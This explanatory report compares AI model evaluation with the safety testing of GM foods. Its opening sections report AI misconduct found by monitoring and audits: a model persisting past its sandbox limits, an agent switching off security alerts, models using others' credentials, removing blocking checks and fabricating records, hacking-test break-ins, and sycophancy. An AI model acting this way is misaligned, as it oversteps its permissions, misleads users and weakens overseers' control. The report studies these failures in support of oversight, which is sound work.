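AI judges are still weak at the latter. Anthropic warns that a judge may call an answer safe because it carries a warning, even though it also contains the dangerous information. In a separate benchmark on the quality of AI safety research proposals, the model tested agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

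Outsiders can also examine the hazard list itself, which may be a better use of their time than another round of attacks. In November 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will review the scope and quality of the company's alignment tests, including how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

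### Staged release

A developer can also let a few people use a model before everyone else does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate precautions for research in sandboxes, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public.

This approach worked with the OpenAI model for long tasks mentioned earlier, which had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that its "existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and it also persisted when it reached the limits of its sandbox. A test lasting a few minutes might have ended before the model reached those limits.

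OpenAI had given the model to only some staff and was watching how they used it, so it could withdraw the model, build new tests from the failures and add monitoring that covered whole runs of work. It then restored access.

Releasing a model to a small group first helps only if somebody watches for the right effects. OpenAI also tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group, and took their approval as a good sign. The choice of group matters too, because engineers at an AI company will quickly discover that an agent deletes files but are less likely to discover that a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier.

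### Monitoring and incident reports

OpenAI monitors models from training onwards, and some of what it finds would be hard to predict. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the office messaging service. The agent took this to include notifications from the security monitoring system and switched them off. A test writer might well think of an agent disabling security alerts to avoid being caught, but probably not of one doing so to follow a user's instruction.

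Monitoring after release can also show how a model's behaviour changes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues graded conversations from the second and third weeks of public use. In a separate comparison of earlier models, they found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in users' requests may explain some of this. A test run only once, before release, cannot measure this variation.

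OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring has limits. It can reveal a problem only if the problem occurs in the work people give the model and the monitor recognises it. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard such as a filter blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next.

Slow harms are also hard to detect. The graders in the deployment study judged only the last reply in each conversation. They could catch a chatbot encouraging someone to depend on it, but could not tell whether that person was seeing less of their friends six months later. Transcripts alone would not show this, so a developer would have to ask the users repeatedly over time.

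After something goes wrong, investigators can learn more from studying one case than from counting cases. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the company's fuller account of the Claude models' break-ins during hacking tests. That account, published on 31 August, goes beyond blaming the faulty test environment.

Anthropic blamed its own security, but it also named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults could show up in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic also told its outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access, monitor them continuously, and check whether the tasks they set are possible.

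### From a discovery to a test item

All of these methods require a person or a model to judge whether a piece of behaviour is bad, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. For example, some readers will think that a model which reports a polluter has done the right thing. Anthropic calls its judge's broadest category, "misaligned behaviour", inherently subjective.

Anthropic also noticed that the judge sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned when its instructions clearly said not to, because the transcript contained something else that seemed worth flagging. Adding categories such as "warrants attention" and "disappointing behaviour" reduced these errors. Such categories also help in a search for unlisted effects, because a judge that can report only what its instructions describe is another fixed test.

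OpenAI's auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Once confirmed, findings like these become fixed tests, whichever method uncovered them. An audit does not show how common a fault is in ordinary use, as RBC-Ukraine notes in its report on OpenAI's account, because the auditor deliberately provokes it. A developer can find out how common the fault is by adding it to the categories in its next deployment simulation.

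Calculator hacking, for example, was on nobody's list in November 2025. By March 2026 it was one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tried to forecast. Their forecast was less accurate for it than for any other category.

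## How are genetically modified foods tested before sale?

The first whole GM food, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994. A year earlier, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had published advice on judging whether such foods were safe. This was difficult partly because hardly any ordinary food has ever passed a safety test. People trust potatoes because they have eaten them for centuries, but a toxicologist who treated the potato as a new chemical would find natural toxins in it and might well reject it. The OECD therefore advised assessors to compare a new food with a conventional one that has a history of safe use, called the comparator. The principle behind this comparison is called substantial equivalence.

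Substantial equivalence is a way of finding differences between a GM plant and its comparator, although the name sounds like a verdict of safety. Codex Alimentarius' *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003), the international standard for foods from GM plants, describes the comparison as the starting point for a safety assessment, not an assessment in itself. If a GM maize has as much vitamin E as its comparator, assessors have no reason to look further at vitamin E, but any new protein it contains needs its own tests. This saves a great deal of work, but the comparator's good safety record is evidence about the GM plant only for the things that were measured in both.

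The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) turns the principle into an especially detailed battery of tests. The developer runs the tests or pays a laboratory to run them, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's scientific adviser on food, assesses the results.

### What the developer inserted, and where

When a company uses the usual methods to add a bacterial gene to maize so that the crop survives a weedkiller, it can't choose exactly where the gene lands. The gene may arrive in several copies, lose a piece, or land inside one of the maize's own genes. The company therefore counts the copies and reads the inserted DNA and the DNA on either side of it to see whether the insertion has interrupted a known gene or deleted any of the plant's DNA.

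The insertion could also create instructions for an unplanned protein. The developer therefore looks for new open reading frames, which are stretches of DNA that have no "stop" signal and that the plant's cells might translate into protein. A program compares each one, however short, with databases of known toxins and allergens. This step directly targets unintended effects, but it can detect only dangers that resemble known ones.

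The developer also measures how much of the intended protein the plant makes in the parts that people or animals eat, using plants from at least three sites or from one site over three seasons. It tests whether the inserted DNA stays the same as the plant reproduces, normally over five generations.

### The comparison in the field

The comparator should match the GM plant in everything except the new gene, so that the comparison reveals the gene's effect. A potato grows from a piece of tuber and is genetically identical to its parent, so the comparator can be the variety the developer modified. Maize reproduces sexually, which shuffles its genes, so the developer has to find as close a relative as possible.

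The developer grows the plants at eight or more sites that represent the places where farmers will grow the crop. Each site normally has at least three commercial varieties as well as the GM plant and its comparator, and each variety is grown in at least four randomly placed plots. The weedkiller-tolerant maize is grown in two sets of plots, one sprayed with the weedkiller and one given ordinary weed control, because the spray might itself change the plant. That makes six kinds of plot, so the trial needs at least 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 plots.

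While the crop is growing, the developer records features such as its yield, shape, flowering time and response to pests and disease. A plant whose chemistry has changed unexpectedly may also grow oddly, so these observations can provide indirect evidence about food safety.

After the harvest, a laboratory measures the plant's composition. The list includes:

- water, protein, fat, carbohydrate and ash
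- important vitamins and minerals
- natural toxins
- anti-nutrients, such as substances that interfere with digestion
- allergens already known in the crop

The OECD publishes a document for each major crop that lists the important compounds. The one for potatoes includes glycoalkaloids, the toxins that led to the withdrawal of the Lenape potato. If the new trait might affect other compounds, the developer adds them to the analysis. These documents serve much the same purpose as an AI developer's hazard list and are similarly incomplete. A typical analysis covers fewer than a hundred of the thousands of compounds a plant makes.

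### Is it different, and is it still normal?

A GM maize never exactly matches the maize it is compared with, because even two plots of the same variety differ. The developer therefore runs two statistical tests on each measurement.

The test of difference compares the GM maize with its comparator and assumes that the two are the same unless there is evidence against this. The test of equivalence compares the GM maize with the commercial varieties and assumes that it lies outside their normal range unless the developer produces evidence that it doesn't.

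The two tests start from opposite assumptions, which protects against a sloppy trial. If a developer grows too few plants, the results will be imprecise and the test of difference will probably find nothing, which looks reassuring. But imprecise results can't show that the maize is within the normal range, so they count against the developer in the test of equivalence.

Take vitamin E as an example, with invented numbers. The comparator averages 20 milligrams per kilogram. The commercial varieties vary, and from that variation the developer calculates equivalence limits of 16 and 25. The developer then estimates the GM maize's average and works out a 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. If the interval includes 20, the test has found no significant difference. If the whole interval lies between 16 and 25, the maize is equivalent to the commercial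 varieties. (The real calculation uses the difference between the plants, usually on a logarithmic scale, but the reasoning is the same.)

The Commission distinguishes seven possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Estimate for GM maize (90% interval) | Different from the comparator? | Equivalent to commercial varieties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 (19–23) | Not shown | Yes |
| 2 | 22 (21–23) | Yes | Yes |
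| 3 | 22 (18–26) | Not shown | More likely than not |
| 4 | 24 (22–26) | Yes | More likely than not |
| 5 | 26 (19–33) | Not shown | Less likely than not |
| 6 | 26 (24–28) | Yes | Less likely than not |
| 7 | 28 (26–30) | Yes | No |

Outcome 5 shows why one test is not enough. The GM maize probably has more vitamin E than normal maize, but the trial was too imprecise for the test of difference to detect a difference. In outcome 2, the GM maize does differ from its comparator, but by no more than one ordinary maize differs from another.

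The developer has to discuss every significant difference and whether it matters biologically, but none of the seven outcomes is an automatic failure. If a compound is outside the range of natural variation, the developer assesses its risk from existing knowledge and may have to test it further. An average of 28 milligrams of vitamin E would probably not be a concern, but a natural toxin that exceeded its upper limit by the same proportion might be.

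Many of the differences will be due to chance. With 90% intervals, about one comparison in ten shows a significant difference even when the plants do not differ, so a developer that measured 60 compounds in two identical plants could expect about six. The Commission acknowledges that some differences will be spurious but wants all of them reported. This is sensible, because a developer allowed to leave out "chance" results could also leave out a real one. The equivalence limits also need scrutiny, because they depend on which commercial varieties the developer grows, and a very varied set gives wide limits that are easy to meet.

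### The new protein

The developer also has to assess every protein that the modification adds to the plant. The developer first uses computer analysis and test-tube experiments to work out the protein's structure and function, compare it with proteins known to be harmful, and find out how heat, acidity and digestive enzymes affect it.

Rats or mice then eat the protein repeatedly for 28 days. A GM plant often makes too little of the protein for such a study, so the developer may test protein made in bacteria, after showing that it is equivalent to the plant's. Because the protein is pure, the animals can receive far more of it than a person would eat. The Commission doesn't want tests of a single large dose, because they reveal little about a food that people eat repeatedly.

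The developer can skip this toxicity testing if both the plant and the protein have a documented history of safe use. EFSA can also rely on its own earlier assessments. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 (application GMFF‐2022‐6595)* covers a soybean with four new proteins. EFSA's GMO panel had already examined proteins identical to two of them and found no safety concern, so it needed to look in detail only at the other two.

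### Checks for allergy

Toxicity tests predict allergies poorly, because tiny amounts of a food that nearly everyone tolerates can kill a few people. No single test can predict whether a protein will cause allergies, so assessors combine several kinds of evidence, an approach they call "weight of evidence."

Developers first check whether the new protein resembles a known allergen. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a program compares the new chain with those of known allergens in stretches of at least 80 amino acids. A match of 35%, or 28 amino acids out of 80, counts as a warning. Developers also check whether the gene for the protein came from an allergenic organism such as the peanut.

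The developer next tests how quickly the protein breaks down in acid and pepsin, a digestive enzyme, because many food allergens survive in the stomach. The Commission accepts that the link between resistance to digestion and allergy is far from perfect, and that the standard test doesn't reproduce conditions in a real stomach. Babies and people with digestive problems may also break proteins down differently.

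If the gene comes from an allergenic source, or if the protein it produces resembles an allergen, the developer tests the protein on blood serum from people with the relevant allergy. Their serum contains IgE antibodies, which set off most of the serious allergic reactions to food. If these antibodies bind to the new protein, it might cause a reaction in people with that allergy.

A serum test only works if someone already has the allergy. If a protein were the first of a new kind of allergen, no one would have antibodies to it, so the developer would have no serum to use. The Commission mentions cell and animal tests that might show whether a protein can cause a new allergy, but no one had validated them for regulatory use when the Commission wrote the rules.

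Some crops, such as soybeans, naturally contain allergens, and a modification could increase the amount. The developer of such a crop therefore compares its natural allergens with those of the comparator.

### Feeding the whole food to rats

The tests described so far examine things that someone chose to measure. In the 90-day feeding study, rats or mice eat the food itself, including any compounds that nobody thought to list. One group gets a diet containing a lot of the GM crop, another gets less, and a control group gets the comparator. Researchers track the animals' weight and health, test their blood, and examine their organs at the end. *Proposed criteria for the evaluation of the scientific quality* explains that researchers make the full range of observations in the standard test guideline even when nobody suspects a particular harm.

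The study can easily miss an effect that occurs in only some animals. If an effect occurs in 5% of rats, the chance that none of the 20 animals in a group has it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Even if one rat does fall ill, that is weak evidence, because rats also fall ill for other reasons. If none of the 20 control rats has the illness, at least five of the 20 rats on the GM diet would need to have it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

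| Share of rats affected | Chance of at least one case among 20 | Chance of five or more cases among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 18% | Almost zero |

The study is better at finding small changes that affect every animal. Suppose rats' livers weigh 10 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 1 gram. With 16 animals per group, researchers have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a diet that makes every liver 1 gram heavier. To detect a half-gram change as reliably, they would need about four times as many animals.

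Toxicologists can compensate for testing a chemical on small groups of animals by giving very high doses. If people eat 1 milligram of an additive per kilogram of body weight, rats can often receive several hundred, which may make a rare effect common. High doses also let regulators set a safe human dose that is conventionally a hundred times lower than the highest dose that did not harm the animals.

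Researchers can't test maize at a hundred times the normal human intake. If maize makes up 5% of a person's diet, a hundredfold increase would mean a diet of 500% maize. Rats eat more than people for their size, which raises the dose somewhat. But a diet of only maize would make them ill from malnutrition, and researchers could not separate that from any effect of the new gene. The Commission therefore sets the top dose at the most the animals can eat without unbalancing their diet. *Enhancing the interpretation of statistical P values in toxicology studies* describes the range of doses as a fundamental difference between testing chemicals and testing whole foods. Researchers also can't extract the harmful part and feed it in bulk, because they are looking for something they haven't identified.

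*Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313* describes a study in which the developer fed rats diets containing 15% or 30% GM soybean, with 16 males and 16 females in each group. An effect that occurs in 5% of rats has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 32. If it occurs in 5% of one sex and none of the other, the chance falls to 56%, because only 16 rats in the group could show it.

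Ninety days is also only about a tenth of a rat's life. The study can reveal changes in adult rats' reproductive organs but doesn't show whether the rats can have healthy young. The Commission requires longer or more specialised studies only if earlier results suggest a reason for them.

EFSA's GMO panel had wanted to use the 90-day animal study only when earlier tests suggested a specific effect to look for. *Advancing human health risk assessment* recounts how the 2013 Regulation made the study compulsory for each new inserted gene construct, even when earlier tests suggested no such effect. The Commission promised to review the requirement by June 2016, but it still applied in January 2026, when the panel assessed the soybean MON 94313. The law therefore required an animal study that the panel did not think was needed.

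The panel's position is reasonable if the field comparison is thorough, since such an insensitive feeding study will rarely add much information. The best argument for keeping the study is that it is the only required test in which animals eat the whole food. There is a separate, much older dispute about whether the full set of tests is adequate.

### Approval in Europe, consultation in America

No company may sell a GM food in the EU until the Commission has authorised it. EFSA gives its opinion, representatives of the member states vote on a draft decision, and the Commission can decide alone if they fail to agree. An authorisation lasts ten years, after which the company must apply to renew it. The Commission can also require monitoring after the food goes on sale. Most GM food must carry a label.

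The final decision is therefore political as well as scientific. For example, the Commission renewed the authorisation of the GM maize NK603 × T25 on 29 June 2026. The European Parliament (2026) later passed a resolution on the renewal, but such resolutions do not bind the Commission.

The United States has no general approval process for GM foods. Under a policy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in 1992, a GM food falls under the same law as any other food, and the company that sells it is responsible for its safety. The FDA must approve a new substance in the food only if it is a food additive, a category that excludes substances experts generally recognise as safe. The FDA has usually presumed that proteins and other substances similar to those already in food don't need this approval.

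Companies can consult the FDA before selling a genetically modified food, and nearly always do. A company sends a summary of its evidence on the plant's composition, the new protein, and possible toxins and allergens. FDA scientists ask questions and may request more data. If they are satisfied, the FDA writes to say that it has no further questions and reminds the company that the company remains responsible for the food's safety. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it in advance, but it never adopted the rule.

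American and European assessors both start by comparing the modified plant with a conventional one, so they use much of the same evidence. But the FDA does not routinely expect a 90-day feeding study, and companies choose much of the method. Some American checks are compulsory. For example, if a plant makes its own insecticide, the Environmental Protection Agency must assess the insecticide, including its safety in food.

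The FDA's voluntary system has been much stronger in practice than it sounds, because a company that skipped the consultation would alarm its customers and could still face legal action over an unsafe food. But it depends on companies wanting the FDA's letter, whereas European law makes review mandatory.

### EFSA's plans for a less fixed battery

After two decades of assessing GM plants, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) wants the choice of tests to depend more on the plant. Companies often cross two or more GM plants to combine their traits, for example resistance to insects and tolerance of a weedkiller. Seed World's *EFSA Opinion Could Streamline Stacked GM Crops* reports that EFSA's panel has already advised that such a cross could sometimes be exempt from comparative field trials. One condition is that none of the new proteins alters the plant's metabolism, because two proteins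 that both alter it might interact.

The panel took a similar approach to new proteins in August 2025. In *Current practice, challenges and future opportunities in the safety assessment*, Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2025) call for assessors to rethink what they want to learn from protein tests, so that the amount of testing is consistent and in proportion to the risk. According to *EFSA Scientific Opinion Calls for Modernised Protein Assessment of GMOs*, the panel still considers weight of evidence the best strategy but wants to strengthen it with new methods and reduce animal testing.

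EFSA's *Protein safety assessment mandate update* (2025), a presentation from the drafting stage, outlines a possible approach. Assessors would begin with what they already know about the protein or an equivalent one. They would ask for animal studies only if they still had concerns, or if safety information was missing or inconclusive. Under the current Regulation, a 28-day study is the default unless the protein has a documented history of safe use.

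The panel also wants experts to agree on what "history of safe use" means. A protein with such a history can skip toxicity testing, but the term is hard to define. If people have eaten a protein in small amounts for centuries, it is not obvious that they can safely eat fifty times as much in a new crop. The opinion is scientific advice and has not changed the law.

### The new European rules on gene editing

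The EU has gone much further for gene-edited plants, whose DNA scientists have changed at a chosen place. Until now, European law has generally treated these plants like other GM plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) will exempt many of them from the GM rules altogether.

The exemption covers "category 1" plants, which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A plant qualifies if its DNA changes stay within set limits:

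- a developer may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at a time, or delete a stretch of any length
- each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such changes
- a developer may insert longer, continuous stretches of DNA if conventional breeders could have obtained them from the plant's relatives, but generally not in a way that interrupts one of the plant's own genes
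- the total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's genome

Most cultivated potatoes have four copies of the genome, so a potato could have up to 80 changes and still qualify. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide don't qualify, however small the change. Transgenic plants, which contain DNA from species they could not breed with, don't qualify either. The invented maize, with its bacterial gene, would still have to go through the full battery.

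A developer who wants to sell a category 1 plant will send EFSA information about the plant's DNA and intended traits. EFSA will have 30 working days to say whether the plant meets the criteria, and the Commission will have another 30 to prepare its decision. Neither body will ask for measurements of nutrients and toxins, a protein study or a feeding study. Seeds will carry the label "NGT-1", but food made from the plants will not need a GM label.

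The exemption applies the logic of substantial equivalence to a plant's DNA instead of to the food. The lawmakers argue that an edited plant is no riskier than a conventional plant with the same kinds of mutation, which doesn't have to pass the GM assessment. This is consistent, but conventional breeding also produced the Lenape potato, which had high levels of toxic glycoalkaloids. A small change in DNA can have a large effect on a plant's chemistry, and under the new rules a breeder could sell an edited potato without having its glycoalkaloids measured in a GM assessment. Ordinary food law would still forbid the sale of unsafe potatoes.

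Edited plants outside category 1 fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, but their test battery will be less fixed. Developers will always have to describe the DNA change and assess how much of the food people are likely to eat. They will have to provide information on composition, toxicity, allergy or nutrition only if someone has identified a specific way the plant might cause harm and assessors need the information to examine it. A 90-day feeding study will therefore no longer be automatic.

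According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the existing GM rules until then. The Commission still has to decide what information developers must submit. The courts may also intervene. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM foods, reports that Slovakia and a German association of organic plant breeders have each brought a case against the Regulation.

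## What did the food tests catch, and what did they miss?

In the early 1990s the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred set out to make a more nutritious soybean. Soybeans contain little methionine, an essential amino acid, so the company added a gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut. Brazil nuts cause allergies in some people, but nobody had established whether this protein caused them.

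Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, tested a genetically modified (GM) soybean containing a Brazil-nut protein, using people allergic to Brazil nuts. In blood serum from eight of nine people, the antibodies involved in allergic reactions bound to both the nut protein and the GM soybean. In skin-prick tests, all three people tested reacted to extracts of Brazil nut and the GM soybean, and none reacted to ordinary soybean. According to TIEE, a collection of ecology teaching materials, Pioneer had paid for the research and dropped the project long before any product reached the market.

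Nine people were enough because most of them reacted. If none of the nine had reacted, up to 28% of people with the allergy might still have reacted (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/9)). The researchers also had suitable serum for the test because the gene came from a food that people were already allergic to.

StarLink, the next crop to raise an allergy concern, did reach the shops. This maize from Aventis CropScience made its own insecticide, a bacterial protein called Cry9C. The protein broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, a warning sign for an allergen, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to sell StarLink as animal feed but not as human food. In 2000 a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested and found traces of StarLink in them.

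In this case the test battery had identified the risk, but the decision based on it failed. The EPA had relied on farmers, grain stores and mills to keep StarLink apart from other maize that looked the same. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a US National Academies committee, recounts that Pioneer had halted its soybean project partly because it could not guarantee that kind of separation. After StarLink, the EPA stopped approving insect-resistant crops for feed alone.

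The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people who reported allergic reactions after eating maize products. Tests on their blood found no sign of an allergy to Cry9C, but the EPA's scientific advisers thought the test was not good enough to rule one out. Nobody has shown that StarLink made anyone ill or settled whether it could have.

### The Australian pea

A beetle called the pea weevil can cut yields of Australian field peas by up to 30%. To protect the crop, CSIRO, the Australian government's research organisation, gave peas a gene from the common bean. The gene makes a protein that blocks alpha-amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, so weevils that eat the peas starve. People have eaten beans containing this protein for a long time.

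In *Transgenic Expression of Bean α-Amylase Inhibitor in Peas* (2005), Prescott, Campbell and colleagues fed mice GM or ordinary peas twice a week for four weeks, then injected the purified protein into a footpad or put it into the lungs. Unlike the mice fed ordinary peas, those fed GM peas developed antibodies, swelling and inflamed lungs. Mice fed pinto beans, which contain a natural form of the protein, did not react to the bean version either. The researchers found that pea plants attach different sugars to the protein than bean plants do, and suggested that this explained the difference.

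Regulators did not routinely ask for such a test. CSIRO destroyed the peas on 18 November 2005, according to Inf'OGM, a French publication on GM organisms. Supporters of GM crops cited the case as evidence that safety testing works, while opponents argued that it showed the usual tests were incomplete.

In *Immunogenicity of GM peas*, a review for the German nature conservation agency, Valenta and Spök (2008) concluded that it was hard to predict whether the usual battery would have caught the pea. The results of a digestion test depend heavily on laboratory conditions, and those of a computer search for similar allergens depend on the database and settings. Assessors could have asked for tests on serum from people with bean allergy, but such people are very rare.

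Valenta and Spök also found a lot wrong with the mouse study. The researchers had not compared the bean and pea versions of the protein in the same experiment, although their main claim was that the two had different effects. They had not ruled out impurities in the purified protein. They had measured a type of antibody that is better evidence of exposure than of allergy. They had also injected the mice in the foot, which is a poor model of eating peas.

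Lee, Reiner and colleagues (2013), in *Genetically Modified α-Amylase Inhibitor Peas Are Not Specifically Allergenic in Mice*, repeated the work in Vienna with peas from the same batches of seed and eight mice per group, up from three to six in the original study. This time, GM peas, beans and even ordinary peas, which don't contain the bean protein, all provoked similar responses in the mice. Ordinary peas contain a related protein called pea lectin, and antibodies against it also bind to the bean protein. The GM peas did not make the mice more sensitive to an unrelated egg protein, although the original study had suggested they might.

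The repeat was not fully independent, because two CSIRO scientists co-wrote both papers. Lee and colleagues also could not explain why the Australian mice had tolerated beans, though they suggested differences in the mice or their feed. But a test that gives the same warning for ordinary peas and beans is weak evidence against a GM pea, so CSIRO may well have destroyed a harmless crop.

The pea had another problem, which the allergy dispute has overshadowed. Rat tests had suggested that it was about as nutritious as ordinary peas, but later studies found that pigs digested much less of its starch and chickens got over 60% less energy from it. The protein was blocking digestion in farm animals as well as in weevils. Heating the peas would have solved this but cost too much, so CSIRO gave up on using them as feed. The effect was unintended but hardly surprising, and the developers found it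 by feeding the peas to the kinds of animals they were meant for.

### The hornless cattle

Gene editing provides a clearer case of a developer missing something. In 2015 two bulls were born without horns after the American company Recombinetics edited the DNA of cattle cells. Farmers usually remove the horns of dairy calves, which is painful, so the bulls attracted a lot of favourable attention. The company said it had made only the change it intended.

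In 2019 FDA scientists searched the bulls' genome sequences for bacterial DNA and found it in both. The company had used a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, to carry the new genetic instructions into the cells, and the whole plasmid, including genes for antibiotic resistance, had ended up in the genome next to the intended edit. The company had checked for accidental edits elsewhere in the genome, but one of its executives told *MIT Technology Review* that nobody had expected the plasmid or looked for it.

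The FDA's scientists found the error by checking existing sequence data for something different. They did not show that the stray plasmid DNA would harm the cattle or anyone who ate them. One bull had six calves at the University of California, Davis, and all six appeared healthy, including the four that inherited the plasmid. Plant developers routinely check for leftover pieces of plasmid, so a standard plant battery would probably have caught the error.

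### What the critics say the battery leaves out

In a 1999 commentary in *Nature*, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called substantial equivalence pseudo-scientific. They argued that regulators had never defined how different a GM food could be before it stopped being "substantially" equivalent, and that the concept served mainly as an excuse for not requiring biological tests. They wanted regulators to treat GM foods more like new chemicals.

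Their complaint about the definition has held up well. Seventeen years later, the National Academies found no simple definition in the regulatory literature and noted that people still disagreed about how much difference should trigger a detailed assessment. The alternative they proposed had a serious difficulty, which they pointed out. Even if rats stayed healthy eating nothing but GM maize, the usual hundredfold safety margin for chemicals would limit it to 1% of the human diet.

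Millstone and his co-authors also objected that the developer of a weedkiller-tolerant soybean had tested the composition of beans from unsprayed plants, although farmers would spray theirs. European rules now require tests on plants from both sprayed and unsprayed plots, which suggests that the critics were right on this point.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, has argued that regulators define "risk" so narrowly that they never ask many reasonable questions. In a 2001 report, he, Claire Marris and colleagues described 55 discussion groups in five European countries. The participants assumed that any new technology would bring surprises, and they did not demand foods with no risk. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM foods, who would benefit, and who would deal with the consequences if the experts were wrong.

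No laboratory test could answer most of these questions. Whether a crop is worth having is a political matter that safety assessors have no authority to settle. But who would notice an unexpected effect is a practical question, and it is worth asking because monitoring of GM foods after sale has been weak.

Testbiotech, a German group that scrutinises GM crops, argues mainly that field trials often leave out the droughts and heavy spraying that crops face on real farms, and that assessors test substances one at a time when people eat them together. For example, some GM maize contains several insecticidal proteins and residues from more than one weedkiller.

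In 2014, the US EPA assessed Enlist Duo, a weedkiller that combines glyphosate and 2,4-D for use on GM crops. The agency received more than 400,000 comments, and some commenters asked whether the two chemicals might be more toxic together. It replied that short-term tests had found the mixture no more toxic than either ingredient. It had no longer-term studies of the mixture, but expected no harm because the permitted exposure to 2,4-D was at least 100 times below the level at which toxic effects might occur. That reasoning is fair if any interaction between the chemicals is modest, but it would not cover one that made them hundreds of times more toxic. Nobody had a particular reason to expect an interaction that large.

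The battery can also fail to represent some of the people who eat the food. The digestion test uses fluid about as acidic as a normal stomach, but pepsin stops working in a much less acidic one. The National Academies describe a study that compared 4,724 children who took acid-reducing medicine for reflux with the same number who had reflux but did not take it. The medicated children were 1.68 times as likely to have a food allergy diagnosis. The medicine may not have caused all of that difference, because doctors tend to give medicine to sicker children. But a protein that breaks down in the test could still survive in the stomachs of the many people whose stomachs are much less acidic.

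### What the critics' opponents say

Scientists who defend GM foods often reply that conventional breeding also has unintended effects. An earlier National Academies report, *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2004), found that every method of changing a plant's genes can alter its composition unexpectedly. In one of its examples, a cross between two potato species produces demissidine, a toxin new to both the crop and the food supply. In the 1980s Sweden banned the sale of a conventionally bred potato because, like the Lenape, it had high levels of glycoalkaloids.

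Maize naturally contains gamma-zein, a protein that resists digestion and might cause allergies, and a speaker told the 2016 committee that GM maize might contain more of it. One study found no significant difference between a GM maize and its conventional counterpart. But Quality Protein Maize, a conventionally bred variety, reportedly has two to three times the usual amount of one form of the protein, and developers of such a variety would not have to submit it to the GM battery.

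This is a good argument against singling out GM foods, but it does not show that the battery is adequate. If conventional breeding can produce a toxic potato, regulators could just as reasonably conclude that they should test more conventional crops. The 2004 committee took roughly that view. It called the policy of choosing which foods to assess purely by breeding method "scientifically unjustified" and wanted the amount of testing to depend on how much the food had changed.

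The same report found no documented case of genetic engineering harming people's health. In 2016, the National Academies completed a much fuller review, which included animal studies, measurements of the foods' composition, and records of disease in people and livestock. They found no differences suggesting that the GM foods then on sale were riskier than their conventional counterparts.

The evidence on the composition of GM crops is extensive. Rod Herman of Dow AgroSciences and William Price, formerly of the FDA, concluded in 2013 that 20 years of research had not supported the fear of unintended changes. The FDA had reviewed 148 GM plants and found them all comparable to conventional crops. Herman worked for a company that sold GM seeds, but other reviewers have reached similar conclusions.

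Crops judged "comparable" can still differ. Of the 62 components Dow reported on for one weedkiller-tolerant soybean, 29 showed no significant difference and 16 did, including protein, several fats and a natural lectin. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 45 comparisons at the usual 5% level, so many of these differences were probably real. Some were also connected, because a bean with more protein must have less of something else. Dow called the differences biologically irrelevant because they were small and the averages lay within the range for other soybeans. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the assumption that anything within the normal range is safe.

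By the mid-2010s, regulators had not refused any GM crop because of an unintended effect. This may be because developers discard more than 99% of their candidate plants, including those that grow oddly, before asking for approval. Unintended effects may also be rare. But regulators would also have refused no crops on these grounds if their tests were poor at finding such effects, so the approval record doesn't show which explanation is right.

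### Did the feeding studies test enough animals?

Two widely publicised animal studies did report harm, but both had serious faults. In 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes containing a snowdrop protein had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. Reviewers for the Royal Society criticised the study's small groups of rats and the nutritional differences between their diets. Those differences made it impossible to attribute the results to genetic modification. The potatoes were experimental and never went on sale.

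In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats that had consumed a GM maize called NK603, the weedkiller Roundup, or both. The study lasted two years and used ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that commonly develops tumours in old age. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it the next year. The National Academies considered the results inconclusive and the statistical analysis incorrect.

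Ten rats of each sex is also the number in the OECD's guideline for 90-day studies. Séralini needed larger groups because he was looking at tumours, which many of his rats would have developed anyway. Small groups also weaken studies that find no harm, because those studies can miss real effects. A National Academies committee calculated that one study of GM maize could reliably detect a rise in female rats' white blood cells only if the rise was at least about 35%. Combining the sexes would have lowered this threshold to about 25%. The committee could not find a justification for treating smaller changes as unimportant.

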